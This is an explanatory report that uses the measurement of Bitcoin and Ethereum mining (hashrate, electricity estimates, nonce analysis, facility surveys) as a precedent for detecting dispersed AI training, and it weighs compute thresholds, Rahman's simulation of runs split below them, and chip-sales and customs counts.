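# Cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for detecting dispersed AI training

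## What do cryptocurrency mining and dispersed AI training have in common?

In cryptocurrency mining, computers maintain the shared ledger of a digital currency such as Bitcoin in return for newly issued coins. Anyone with a suitable machine and affordable electricity can take part, and mining has spread to homes, warehouses, hijacked computers and industrial sites in many countries. Since about 2017, researchers, utilities, police forces and regulators have tried to measure mining, and to find the machines when it involves theft or breaks a ban.

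Dispersed AI training is newer than cryptocurrency mining. A developer trains one AI model on groups of chips at many separate sites, which exchange data over the internet, instead of keeping all the chips in one data centre as is normal. Governments now attach legal duties to the largest training runs, and some researchers want an international treaty to cap them. A developer who split a run over many small sites might escape both the duties and any such cap. Regulators have almost no experience of searching for these sites, but the search for miners has produced several methods whose track record is known.

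### How mining works

Bitcoin, which the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto launched in 2009, keeps its accounts in a public record shared by its users instead of at a bank. Roughly every ten minutes, the network adds a batch of transactions, called a block, to this record. Miners compete to add each block through a process called proof of work. A miner's machine combines the proposed block with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a function that returns a long, random-looking value, called a hash. If the hash is below a set target, the block is valid and the miner wins. Otherwise, the machine changes the number and tries again. Nobody knows a shortcut, so a valid block is evidence of a very large number of guesses, and anyone can check it with a single calculation. The winner collects newly minted bitcoins, an amount that halves about every four years, and the block's transaction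 fees (Neumueller, 2023, *Bitcoin electricity consumption*).

The hashrate is the number of guesses per second made by one machine or by the whole network. When miners add machines, someone finds the winning number sooner and blocks arrive too fast. The Bitcoin software therefore resets the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks. The difficulty is a public setting that determines how many guesses a block takes on average. When it rises, each miner needs more hashrate to earn the same reward.

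A small miner working alone could wait decades for that reward. In March 2023 the network ran at about 332 EH/s (one EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second), while a leading machine from the previous year ran at 140 trillion guesses per second. At those rates, the machine would find a block about once every 45 years. Most miners therefore join a mining pool, a service that divides the search among its members, combines their hashrate and shares the winnings in proportion to the work each has done.

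The first miners used ordinary personal computers. By October 2010, Neumueller writes, they had turned to graphics processing units (GPUs), video game chips that do many simple calculations in parallel and mined about six times as efficiently. Reconfigurable chips overtook GPUs in 2011, and in 2013 manufacturers delivered the first ASIC miners, machines built for one mining calculation and useless for anything else. Observers predicted at the time that ASICs would move mining from homes to professional data centres, and for Bitcoin they largely did. Small sites survived where electricity was cheap, subsidised or stolen, and much of the detection work has taken place at those sites.

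### Why AI training normally happens in one place

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, chips run text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next fragment of text (a token), calculate how to adjust each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and make those adjustments. They repeat this step many thousands of times. Researchers usually state the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The rule gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP for that run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 80 times as much.

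Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for that run. H100s are AI accelerators, chips made for AI calculations, and none can hold a model of this size alone. The chips divide the model and the text between them and must exchange intermediate results and calculated changes to the model at every step. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the connections this requires. Data moves at hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers, with delays of a few millionths of a second. Over a home connection, a single exchange for a model with billions of parameters would take tens of minutes, though the training step itself takes less than a second. The usual methods also keep all chips synchronized, so one broken device stalls the rest. Meta's engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and could cope because they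 controlled the whole cluster and had spare machines.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest AI training runs well above 100 megawatts, the amount about 80,000 households use. It adds that regulators find such centralised computing attractive because it is easy to detect and few companies own it.

Low-communication training reduces the need to keep all the chips in one building. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, introduced a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps on its own share of the text before the groups exchange a summary of what changed and average the results. Eight groups performed as well as ordinary synchronised training while communicating 500 times less.

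Covenant-72B shows how far dispersed training had come by March 2026. Participants connected over ordinary internet links, trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold, so their chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. At most 20 participants contributed to any one round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The model scored roughly level with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text. It got 67.1 per cent against Llama's 65.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6 against 84.3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison shows that dispersed training can produce a competent model of that size but gives little indication of how such training compares with the frontier. Lidin and colleagues call theirs the largest run of its kind. 0G Labs (2026),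 a rival company, disputes this in a press release and claims a 107-billion-parameter model from July 2025, though a parameter count alone does not show which run used more compute.

Avraham and colleagues used lower-end hardware. They trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, whose owners joined or left throughout. Per unit of computing power, the run was 63 per cent as productive as a conventional H100 cluster would have been. By the same rule of thumb, it used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a twentieth of the total for Covenant-72B.

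Both projects were open, and their organisers wanted attention. Kryś and colleagues call this community-driven training "decentralised" and reserve "distributed" for runs in which one party coordinates several distant sites. Large AI companies already do distributed training because few places can supply enough power for the biggest runs, but each of their sites is huge. A developer trying to hide its training would combine the companies' central control with the volunteers' small sites.

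### The thresholds that make small sites matter

Lawmakers use training compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless other evidence shows otherwise, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes. Both laws apply to developers, who know how much compute they have used, so a regulator would need to search for hardware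 only if a developer did not disclose it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has proposed much stricter rules. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Because the parties would not trust one another, the coalition would also locate the world's AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, and sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. No government has adopted the plan, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist.

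Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would need two years to perform 10^24 operations and about twenty years for 10^25. An evader would therefore have to connect several sites, which the proposal also forbids. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes a definition that treats chips networked to perform a workload together as one cluster, wherever they are. This is hard to enforce because an inspector who finds one such site will find only a legal number of chips there.

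An earlier American executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, set a far higher threshold, requiring reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The concern about small sites therefore depends heavily on the rule. Under the EU and California rules, they matter because they could be used to conceal a run, while under the MIRI plan any unmonitored site above a very low limit would itself be a violation.

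### Whether a run could be split below the thresholds

Rahman (2026), who works at MIRI, tested the institute's own proposed limit in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* He considered a well-funded developer who keeps each site, or node, at or below 16 H100-equivalents, connects the nodes at 100 megabits per second, and has up to about two years to train while the authorities actively search.

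The study simulates training runs without training a model. It starts from the raw number of operations the chips would perform and multiplies this by a series of penalties, which Rahman fitted to published experiments. Synchronising infrequently reduces useful compute by 2 to 10 per cent, and compressing the updates reduces it by about 1 per cent. The largest penalty comes from averaging many copies of a model that have drifted apart, which leaves 15 to 90 per cent of the useful compute in the modelled runs. A further penalty applies where several nodes must share one copy of the model. The product is the compute a single cluster would need to do the same work. A last correction allows for the limited memory of small nodes, which forces the developer to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient.

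On these assumptions, dispersed training could evade every threshold. Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. At 10^25, dispersed training costs about three times as much as training on a single cluster. MIRI has since changed its proposal so that a site also counts as a cluster if it has more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that this change would raise the cost of a 10^25 run by about half and require roughly five times as many nodes.

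A training run can cross a legal threshold without producing a good model. After the last correction, the 10^26 run yields a model that a single cluster could match with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Rahman objects that the correction is too harsh on moderately overtrained models, which developers often prefer because they are cheaper to run. But at 10^26 the simulated model receives about fifty times the efficient amount of training, which is far beyond moderate. His conclusion that dispersed runs could equal current frontier models is therefore much less well supported than his conclusion about the legal thresholds.

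The other weakness is extrapolation, which Rahman acknowledges. The lowest threshold, 10^24, is about twice the compute of Covenant-72B, the largest published run he draws on, while the EU's is about 20 times and California's about 200 times as high as that run. He bases the main penalties on experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters, and extrapolates them to up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumes that the evader has enough fresh text to train on and that all nodes finish on time. Covenant-72B does not demonstrate training below the MIRI limit either, because its organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents on Rahman's performance figures for that generation. The claim about 10^24 looks solid and the one about 10^25 plausible, but at 10^26 the simulation is closer to an informed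 guess.

Rahman adds that the extra cost makes such a scheme unattractive today, and that only a developer blocked by regulation would pay it. He expects electrical and traffic monitoring to miss small nodes, and has more confidence in a chip register, whistleblowers and inspections.

### How much, where and what

Detection can mean finding out how much computing is going on in total, where it is, or what the machines are doing, and a method that works for one of these may be useless for the others. Bitcoin's difficulty gives a good estimate of the world's total hashrate but doesn't show where the machines are. A utility that notices an odd pattern of electricity use knows the address, but the customer may be growing cannabis instead of mining. Working out what the machines are doing is even harder with AI, because a room of accelerators may be answering chatbot queries, running scientific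 simulations or training a model. Rahman warns that even an inspector who has found a node may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger training run.

Several differences between mining and training affect how well a detection method will carry over. Each mined block is public proof that somebody did the work, whereas training produces a file of parameters that the developer can keep private. The open projects are a partial exception. Lidin and colleagues coordinated Covenant-72B through a blockchain and could count participants from its records, but a covert developer would have no reason to keep such records.

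Mining and dispersed training also have different financial incentives. Neumueller's estimates assume that miners will not run hardware at a loss, so an outsider can infer a lot about their behaviour from bitcoin and electricity prices. A developer or state that wants a forbidden model may accept triple the cost and earn nothing from it, so an outsider can infer much less about its behaviour from prices.

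Training needs far more data traffic than mining. A miner only has to receive a short description of the current block and occasionally send back a candidate solution. In each round of training Covenant-72B, every participant had to share an update and then download everyone else's. Each update would have been about two gigabytes, based on the model's size and the reported compression.

Finally, ASIC miners have only one use, so any shipment of them is mining capacity. AI accelerators have many uses, nearly all of them lawful, and consumer GPUs have even more. People mined Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, on GPUs until it abandoned proof of work in September 2022, and they could then use the same cards for games, graphics or AI.

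## How is Bitcoin's electricity use worked out from its hashrate?

Bitcoin miners do not register with any authority, and no one meters them as a group, so researchers estimate their electricity use from Bitcoin's blocks, which are public. They calculate how many guesses miners must have made to produce those blocks, and then how much electricity machines would need to make that many guesses. The first calculation follows from Bitcoin's rules and is accurate to within a few per cent. The second depends on which machines the miners own, and researchers have got it wrong more than once.

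### From difficulty to hashrate

Anyone can read the current difficulty from the latest block. At a difficulty of 1, a miner needs about 2^32 guesses (4.3 billion) on average to find a valid block, and the average rises in proportion to the difficulty. Because the network aims for one block every 600 seconds,

hashrate ≈ difficulty × 2^32 / 600 guesses per second.

A difficulty of 140 trillion means about 6 × 10^23 guesses per block. Dividing by 600 seconds per block gives 10^21 guesses per second, or 1,000 EH/s. That is close to the network's recent hashrate. The US Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) puts the daily average in March 2026 between 840 and 1,600 EH/s.

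The 600 seconds between blocks is only a target, so an estimate for a given day should use the number of blocks miners actually found. If they found 150 instead of the expected 144, the estimate rises by about 4 per cent. But chance alone typically moves a day's count by about 12 blocks, or 8 per cent, and a week's count by about 3 per cent. This problem affected the best-known index of Bitcoin's electricity use, run by the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance. According to the centre's *Change Log*, the index showed a new power figure every 30 seconds until May 2021, when the centre switched to daily figures because the real-time hashrate was unreliable. The centre also averages its results over seven days.

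This step is useful because it counts every miner. A machine adds the same amount to the network's hashrate whether it runs in a licensed warehouse, on stolen electricity in a flat, or on a private gas generator.

### From hashrate to electricity

Engineers rate mining machines in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy a machine uses for a trillion guesses. Multiplying the hashrate in terahashes per second by this figure gives the power the machines draw, in watts. Multiplying that power by the power usage effectiveness (PUE) adds the electricity for cooling and other equipment on the site.

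At 1,000 EH/s, which is a billion terahashes per second, machines averaging 20 J/TH draw 20 billion watts, or 20 gigawatts (GW). Over the 8,760 hours of a year that comes to about 175 terawatt-hours (TWh). The answer moves in direct proportion to the J/TH figure:

| Average efficiency (J/TH) | Power at the machines (GW) | Electricity per year (TWh) | With a PUE of 1.10 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 131 | 145 |
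| 20 | 20 | 175 | 193 |
| 25 | 25 | 219 | 241 |
| 30 | 30 | 263 | 289 |

The blocks do not contain the J/TH figure, which in principle could vary widely. The Congressional Research Service quotes a comparison in which a hashrate of 14 TH/s could come from one Antminer S9, a 2016 mining machine, drawing 1,372 watts, or from more than half a million PlayStation 3 consoles drawing 40 megawatts. The electricity for the consoles would cost far more than the bitcoins are worth, so nobody mines that way, and the main estimates use the same reasoning to narrow the range.

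### The Cambridge index

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance launched the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index (CBECI) in July 2019. According to its *Methodology*, the centre's researchers adapted an approach first developed by Marc Bevand. They keep a list of more than 100 mining machines with their efficiencies, and each day they exclude those that would lose money.

A machine stays on the list if the income from a terahash at least covers the cost of the electricity used to calculate it. The income per terahash is the daily income of all miners divided by the number of terahashes they calculate that day. Dividing this by the price of electricity gives a profitability threshold in J/TH. The centre assumes that miners pay $0.05 per kilowatt-hour on average worldwide, a figure it took from conversations with miners.

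Since April 2024 miners have earned 3.125 new bitcoins per block, or about 450 a day. At the 5 March 2026 price of $70,995 given by the Congressional Research Service, that was worth about $32 million a day, excluding transaction fees. With the network at 1,000 EH/s, the threshold comes out at about 27 J/TH. A MicroBT Whatsminer M50S, at 26 J/TH, would just stay on the list, while the old Antminer S9, at 98 J/TH, would be well above the threshold. If electricity cost $0.10 per kWh, the threshold would fall to about 13 J/TH and most machines in use would drop out.

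From the machines that remain, the centre calculates three figures:

- The lower bound assumes that every miner uses the most efficient machine available, at sites with almost no overhead (a PUE of 1.01).
- The upper bound assumes that every miner uses the least efficient machine that still pays, with a PUE of 1.20.
- The best guess assumes a mixture of profitable machines, with newer models counting for more, and a PUE of 1.10.

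In the example above, with the best machine at 12 J/TH and the worst at 26, the bounds would be about 106 and 273 TWh a year. Published bounds have been much further apart. The Electricity Forum's *How Bitcoin's vast energy use could burst its bubble* cites a Cambridge range of 40 to 445 TWh, with a central estimate of about 130. The Cambridge centre calls both bounds hypothetical, so people usually quote the central estimate, and its accuracy depends on the assumed mix of machines.

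The model assumes that miners want to make a profit, which is reasonable for a large industry but can make its estimates too low. Before July 2010 bitcoin had no recorded market price, so the model puts electricity use at zero, although enthusiasts were already mining. The centre estimates that they used fewer than 85 ordinary processors, so the error is negligible. The assumption matters more today because miners who pay much less than $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, or steal their electricity, can profitably run machines that the model treats as switched off. The index counts these miners' guesses but attributes them to more efficient machines than the ones they use. If such miners supply a large part of the hashrate, the best-guess estimate is too low.

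### How Cambridge corrected its figures

Until August 2023 the best guess gave every profitable model an equal share of the network's hashrate. This worked well enough when margins were thin, because old machines then failed the profitability test. In 2021 the price of bitcoin soared and many old models passed it again. The Antminer S9 runs at 11.5 TH/s, and the newest machines at the time ran at around 100 TH/s. To give both models the same share of the hashrate, miners would have needed nearly nine S9s for each new machine. "This doesn't make sense," Neumueller, who leads the centre's work on the index, said of the old assumption in Blockworks' *Why did Cambridge revise its bitcoin electricity consumption index?*

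China's ban on mining that year made the assumption even less plausible. Miners forced out of China competed for space elsewhere, and some new machines sat in warehouses because no site could take them. As Neumueller argued when he announced the revision, operators short of space would surely have replaced their oldest machines first.

The revised model gives a machine full weight in its first year, then lowers the weight by 20 percentage points each year until it reaches zero after five years. Neumueller's team based this schedule on how listed mining companies depreciate their equipment. They also assumed that a new type of machine takes two months to reach miners and start running. If only two types were profitable, a new one at 15 J/TH and a four-year-old one at 26 J/TH, weighting them equally would give an average of 20.5 J/TH, while the new weights would give about 17 J/TH.

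The revision cut the estimate for 2021 from 104 to 89 TWh and the estimate for 2022 from 105.3 to 95.5 TWh. The hashrate figures did not change, so the whole reduction for 2021 came from the assumed energy use per terahash, which fell from 74.2 to 63.6 J/TH. Estimates for earlier years hardly changed, because machines were improving so fast then that old models soon became unprofitable.

Neumueller used two methods to test the idea that new machines drive the hashrate. One relied on US import records, which list mining machines by weight. He calculated the hashrate per kilogram from four models made by Canaan, one of the three main manufacturers. At that rate, machines imported between March 2022 and March 2023 would have added about 56 EH/s in the United States. He scaled this up using the country's share of the world's hashrate, taken from the centre's own map of where miners are, and got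 a worldwide increase of 147 EH/s, compared with an observed increase of 131 EH/s.

The match is encouraging, but the calculation has several uncertainties. Canaan sells less than a fifth of the world's mining machines, so the weight of its models may not be representative. Some machines imported in the last months may not have been running by March 2023. The scaling also assumes that the United States bought new machines in proportion to its existing hashrate, although miners were moving there at the time. An overestimate of this size is not a great concern in itself, since some new machines replace old ones and leave the total unchanged. The larger limitation is that the records show how many new machines arrived but not how much electricity the network used. They also cover the year after the one with the biggest correction.

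For 2021, Neumueller used Canaan's sales figures. Canaan's newest model made up 44.8 per cent of the hashrate it had sold since 2017. The old index attributed 12.1 per cent of the network's hashrate to machines less than a year old, and the revised index 20.9 per cent. For machines less than three years old, the revised index and Canaan's sales both gave roughly three-quarters, compared with 59 per cent in the old index. The revision therefore moved the estimate in the right direction and may not have gone far enough. However, one manufacturer's sales are weak evidence for the exact amount.

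The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) made a broader check of the index, using a survey of 49 mining companies that together ran about 48 per cent of the network's hashrate. Their machines averaged 28.2 J/TH in June 2024, while the index assumed 25.3. The centre calculated annual electricity use of 138.2 TWh from the survey and 137.4 TWh from the index, and took the agreement as a sign that outsiders can estimate the total with reasonable accuracy.

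The two totals agree partly by coincidence, because only the index includes cooling and other overhead. The survey figure of 138 TWh comes from multiplying the network's hashrate at the time, 558.7 EH/s, by 28.2 J/TH over a year. Adding the index's 10 per cent for overhead would raise it to about 152 TWh, about 10 per cent above the index. That is still a good result for a method that measures no machine directly, but it is weaker support than two nearly identical totals suggest. Both calculations also use the same hashrate, so the comparison tests only the efficiency figure.

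The survey probably also overstates the industry's efficiency. Forty-one per cent of respondents were publicly listed companies, and larger companies tended to run more efficient machines. Among all respondents, efficiency ranged from 18.0 to 71.4 J/TH. Small illegal miners are unlikely to have responded.

### Reading machine types from the blocks

For a time, Cambridge used a more direct source on the mix of machines. Each block contains the number that made it valid, called the nonce. A mining machine's chips divide up the possible nonces in a way that depends on its design, so some models try certain values more often than others. Over thousands of blocks, the winning nonces form visible bands and gaps. Coin Metrics, a company that sells blockchain data, used these patterns to estimate how much of the hashrate came from particular models.

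In July 2021 the centre added Coin Metrics' estimates for two old Bitmain machines, the Antminer S7 and S9, to its best guess. It removed them in May 2022 because the analysis appeared to overstate how many of these machines were still running, and it went back to assuming equal shares, for past years too. It had to abandon that assumption fifteen months later. Others kept using nonces, including the Hashrate Index, whose *Bitcoin Mining Energy Consumption Index* combines Coin Metrics' data on the S7 and S9 with data on newer models.

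Nonce analysis is attractive because it uses public records and does not depend on miners' honesty or the price of electricity. However, it can only identify mining machine models whose patterns analysts already know, and it requires many blocks. A few thousand unusual machines among millions would leave no visible trace.

### Rival estimates and the latest figures

Estimates by other researchers once differed widely but have since come closer together. Two studies from late 2018 on the Cambridge centre's list of earlier work put Bitcoin's consumption at 105 TWh a year (Hass McCook) and 30 TWh a year (Max Krause and Thabet Tolaymat). In January 2022 the investment company CoinShares published an estimate of 89 TWh, the same as Cambridge's revised figure for 2021. In June 2023 Coin Metrics estimated 117.4 TWh from nonce analysis. Cambridge's revised index showed 70.4 TWh from January to mid-August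 that year, equivalent to about 113 TWh over a full year.

A 2021 review by Lei and colleagues compared 22 studies and, according to the centre, judged the Cambridge model the closest to best practice. The version they assessed later turned out to overstate Bitcoin's electricity use in 2021 by about 17 per cent.

Digiconomist, a website run by the Dutch economist Alex de Vries, has usually published higher figures. The Cambridge list includes its estimate of 204 TWh. In April 2026, *Мережа Біткоїна споживає електроенергії більше, ніж Україна та більшість країн світу*, an article in the Ukrainian trade publication PSM7, gave Digiconomist's estimate as more than 170 TWh and Cambridge's as 120 to 150 TWh.

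De Vries starts from the miners' income instead of their machines, and estimates how much of that income they spend on electricity. The simplest form of this economic approach assumes that miners keep adding machines until electricity uses up everything they earn. In the example above, miners earn $32 million a day, which would buy about 233 TWh a year at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. Assuming that every machine is exactly at the profitability threshold gives the same answer, so it is best read as a ceiling. The result also closely follows the price of bitcoin. At the price at the end of 2024, $93,390, the same calculation would give about 307 TWh, even if no one had plugged in another machine. Miners respond to prices by buying equipment over several years, but over a few months the estimate can rise or fall much faster than their electricity use.

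The hashrate alone is a misleading guide to electricity use. Between the start of 2021 and the end of 2024, it rose by 455 per cent, while the index's estimate of electricity use rose by 111 per cent, because mining machines became much more efficient.

The index stood at 183 TWh a year at the end of 2024. Neumueller has since presented preliminary results from a second survey, which put consumption in December 2025 at about 190 TWh, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. The index's latest reading, from around September 2026, is about 151 TWh, as quoted in *Myth*, an article by 21shares, which sells cryptocurrency funds. Part of the difference may be a real fall in consumption, since bitcoin was worth much less in early 2026 than at the end of 2024, and falling prices push miners to switch off older machines. Part may come from the index's method,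 because the model drops those machines when the price falls, whether or not their owners have switched them off.

### Ethereum and its graphics cards

Ethereum's mining hardware, mainly GPUs, is a closer parallel to AI hardware. Ethereum's designers made its proof of work hard to speed up with specialised chips so that people at home could compete with mining companies. ASIC miners for Ethereum did appear, but for years they were not much more efficient than GPUs.

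The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated Ethereum's electricity use in much the same way as Bitcoin's, with a list of nearly 100 devices, a profitability threshold, and the same three PUE values. It assumed an electricity price of $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, twice the Bitcoin figure. It also checked whether each GPU had enough memory to mine, which is unnecessary for Bitcoin. Ethereum miners had to hold a large, steadily growing file in GPU memory, and a card could no longer mine once the file outgrew its memory. The Centre removed each such card from the list on the relevant date, even if it would have been profitable.

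To mine, a GPU needs a computer around it, with a processor, a motherboard, fans and a power supply that loses some electricity as heat. To account for this extra consumption, the centre relied on a 2021 study by Kyle McDonald, which estimated Ethereum's consumption from the hashrate and the efficiency of the cards, then added what the rest of the equipment uses. Based on his figures, the centre added 3 per cent for other components and assumed that the power supply delivers 90 per cent of the electricity it takes from the socket. A set of cards drawing 1,000 watts therefore counts as about 1,144 watts at the socket, and about 1,260 watts after allowing for the site's overhead.

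The centre also lacked reliable data about the cards. GPU makers rarely publish mining speeds, so it took most of them from independent testers. It knew of no reliable data on which cards miners owned, so it gave every profitable model an equal share, a simplification it later dropped for Bitcoin. Many owners adjusted their cards to run faster or use less power, and the testers' results may not reflect this. The estimates for Ethereum are therefore rougher than those for Bitcoin, even though its hashrate was just as public.

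Ethereum's hashrate disappeared in a single day in September 2022, when the network switched to a system in which participants put up a deposit of the currency instead of doing calculations. This switch is known as the Merge. The network now uses 7.87 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum's climate footprint with new precision* (2026), and Mathew (2026), in *Ethereum News*, reports that its electricity use fell by 99.98 per cent.

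The Congressional Research Service cites news reports that some Ethereum miners then shut down and others moved to smaller currencies that still used proof of work. Those who stopped mining dropped out of every hashrate estimate immediately, whatever they did with their cards afterwards.

### Counting the mines directly

Governments can also look for mines and add up their electricity use. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) tried this in early 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

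For one of its two estimates for 2023, the agency took the Cambridge bounds for the whole world and assumed that 38 per cent of mining took place in the United States, a share based on the centre's map for December 2021. This gave between 25 and 91 TWh, or 0.6 to 2.3 per cent of the country's electricity demand. Nearly all of that range comes from the Cambridge bounds, which are uncertain because of the machines, but the US share is uncertain too.

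For its other estimate, the agency listed 137 mining facilities and found the maximum power demand of 101 of them, a combined 10.3 GW. Assuming that they ran at 80 per cent of capacity, it estimated that they used about 70 TWh a year. This falls within the range of the first estimate, but that range is so wide that the agreement is weak evidence. Seventy TWh would also be about half of the 137 TWh that the Cambridge index showed for the whole world in mid-2024. Either the American share had grown well beyond 38 per cent, or the mines ran less than the agency assumed, or the Cambridge figure was too low. The Cambridge survey gives some support to the first explanation. Its respondents had 75 per cent of their hashrate in the United States, although American companies were overrepresented among them.

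The list was incomplete, and the agency mapped only the 52 facilities for which it had both location and capacity. Mines with their own generators are also difficult to count through utilities. In New York, a draft state report from May 2025 covered 11 operators that used 7.7 TWh a year, of which 1.6 TWh came from plants on their own sites.

To get better data, the EIA asked the White House's Office of Management and Budget for emergency permission to survey mining companies and received it in January 2024. Mining companies sued, and on 1 March the agency withdrew the survey as part of its negotiations with them. By April 2026 it had not tried again to collect data from miners.

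In March 2026 the agency announced three voluntary pilot studies of data centres' electricity use. It told Senators Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren that it plans to follow the pilots with one or more mandatory surveys, this time after the usual public notice and comment.

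## Can the compute used for AI training be added up in the same way?

Anyone can calculate how much Bitcoin mining is going on from the public record of blocks, but no such record exists for AI training. Researchers instead count chips, estimate the compute used to train published models, or ask companies. The results describe the AI industry fairly well, but their errors are hundreds of times larger than the amount of hardware needed for one slow, hidden run.

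### Why outsiders can measure hashrate

Bitcoin miners must publish their results to earn anything. A miner who kept a valid block secret would lose new bitcoins worth about $220,000 at the March 2026 price. Losing guesses are not recorded, but they occur in a known proportion to winning ones, so the number of blocks reflects the guesses of all miners, including those who have never found a block. Every machine performs the same calculation, so guesses from different machines can be added without conversion.

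The estimate of electricity use also depends on miners switching off machines that lose money, as most of them do.

Neither total identifies hidden miners. Cambridge's survey covered about half of the hashrate. The rest came from hobbyists, illegal miners and companies that didn't take part, and nothing in the blocks distinguishes these groups.

### What a finished model reveals

The usual estimate of training compute requires both the number of parameters and the amount of text processed during training, but the size of a finished AI model indicates only the number of parameters.

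An outsider could try to estimate the compute from the model's performance, but similar performance can come from very different amounts of compute. Rahman uses an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, so an observer relying on last year's models would guess too high. Dispersed training would lead the observer to guess too low. In Rahman's simulation, a run on small sites with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B used yields a model that a single cluster could match with about a third of that compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also lists distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, among the ways around a compute threshold.

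Some researchers want an equivalent of the block for AI training that would prove a run used the compute its developer claims. One approach is for trusted chips to repeat part of a declared run and compare the results. Baker, Kulp and colleagues say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that this approach still has unsolved technical problems. Ansari puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms he reviews. Repeating part of a run also takes far more work than checking a block, and is possible only if the developer has declared the run.

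A developer loses much less than a miner by staying silent, because keeping a model private forfeits no automatic reward. Prices are also a weaker guide to what the developer will do, because outsiders can look up the price of bitcoin but not what a forbidden model is worth to its developer.

### Counting the chips

The nearest thing to a world total for AI compute is *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI. Chipmakers rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch usually estimates them from revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it takes quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it between chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. Epoch puts the average price of an H100 in 2024 between $25,000 and $32,000, so a billion dollars of H100 sales would mean between about 31,000 and 40,000 chips.

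Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided one good check on this method. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total number of chips is nearly right, but a Blackwell chip has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so its total in H100-equivalents is about 7 per cent too low. That is a respectable result for an estimate based on accounts and press reports. Epoch has less confidence in its figures for other companies, especially Amazon, and most of its 90 per cent ranges span a factor of about two.

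According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and about 16 million of those were running, assuming chips start work one quarter after their sale. The stock has grown since then. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

The count leaves out gaming GPUs, although Avraham and colleagues trained their model mostly on consumer cards. It also leaves out Nvidia chips sold before 2022 and does not subtract scrapped chips. These gaps hardly affect a world total dominated by recent sales, but they matter more in a search for a few hundred chips, which could easily be older ones.

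Customs records help show where chips went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses them to estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can also expose smuggling. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in the largest American smuggling case, the difference would be around 100,000 chips. The records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as the timing of shipments or goods passing through a third country. A gap of $31 million, the hardware cost of Rahman's simulated run of 10^25 FLOP, would therefore attract no attention.

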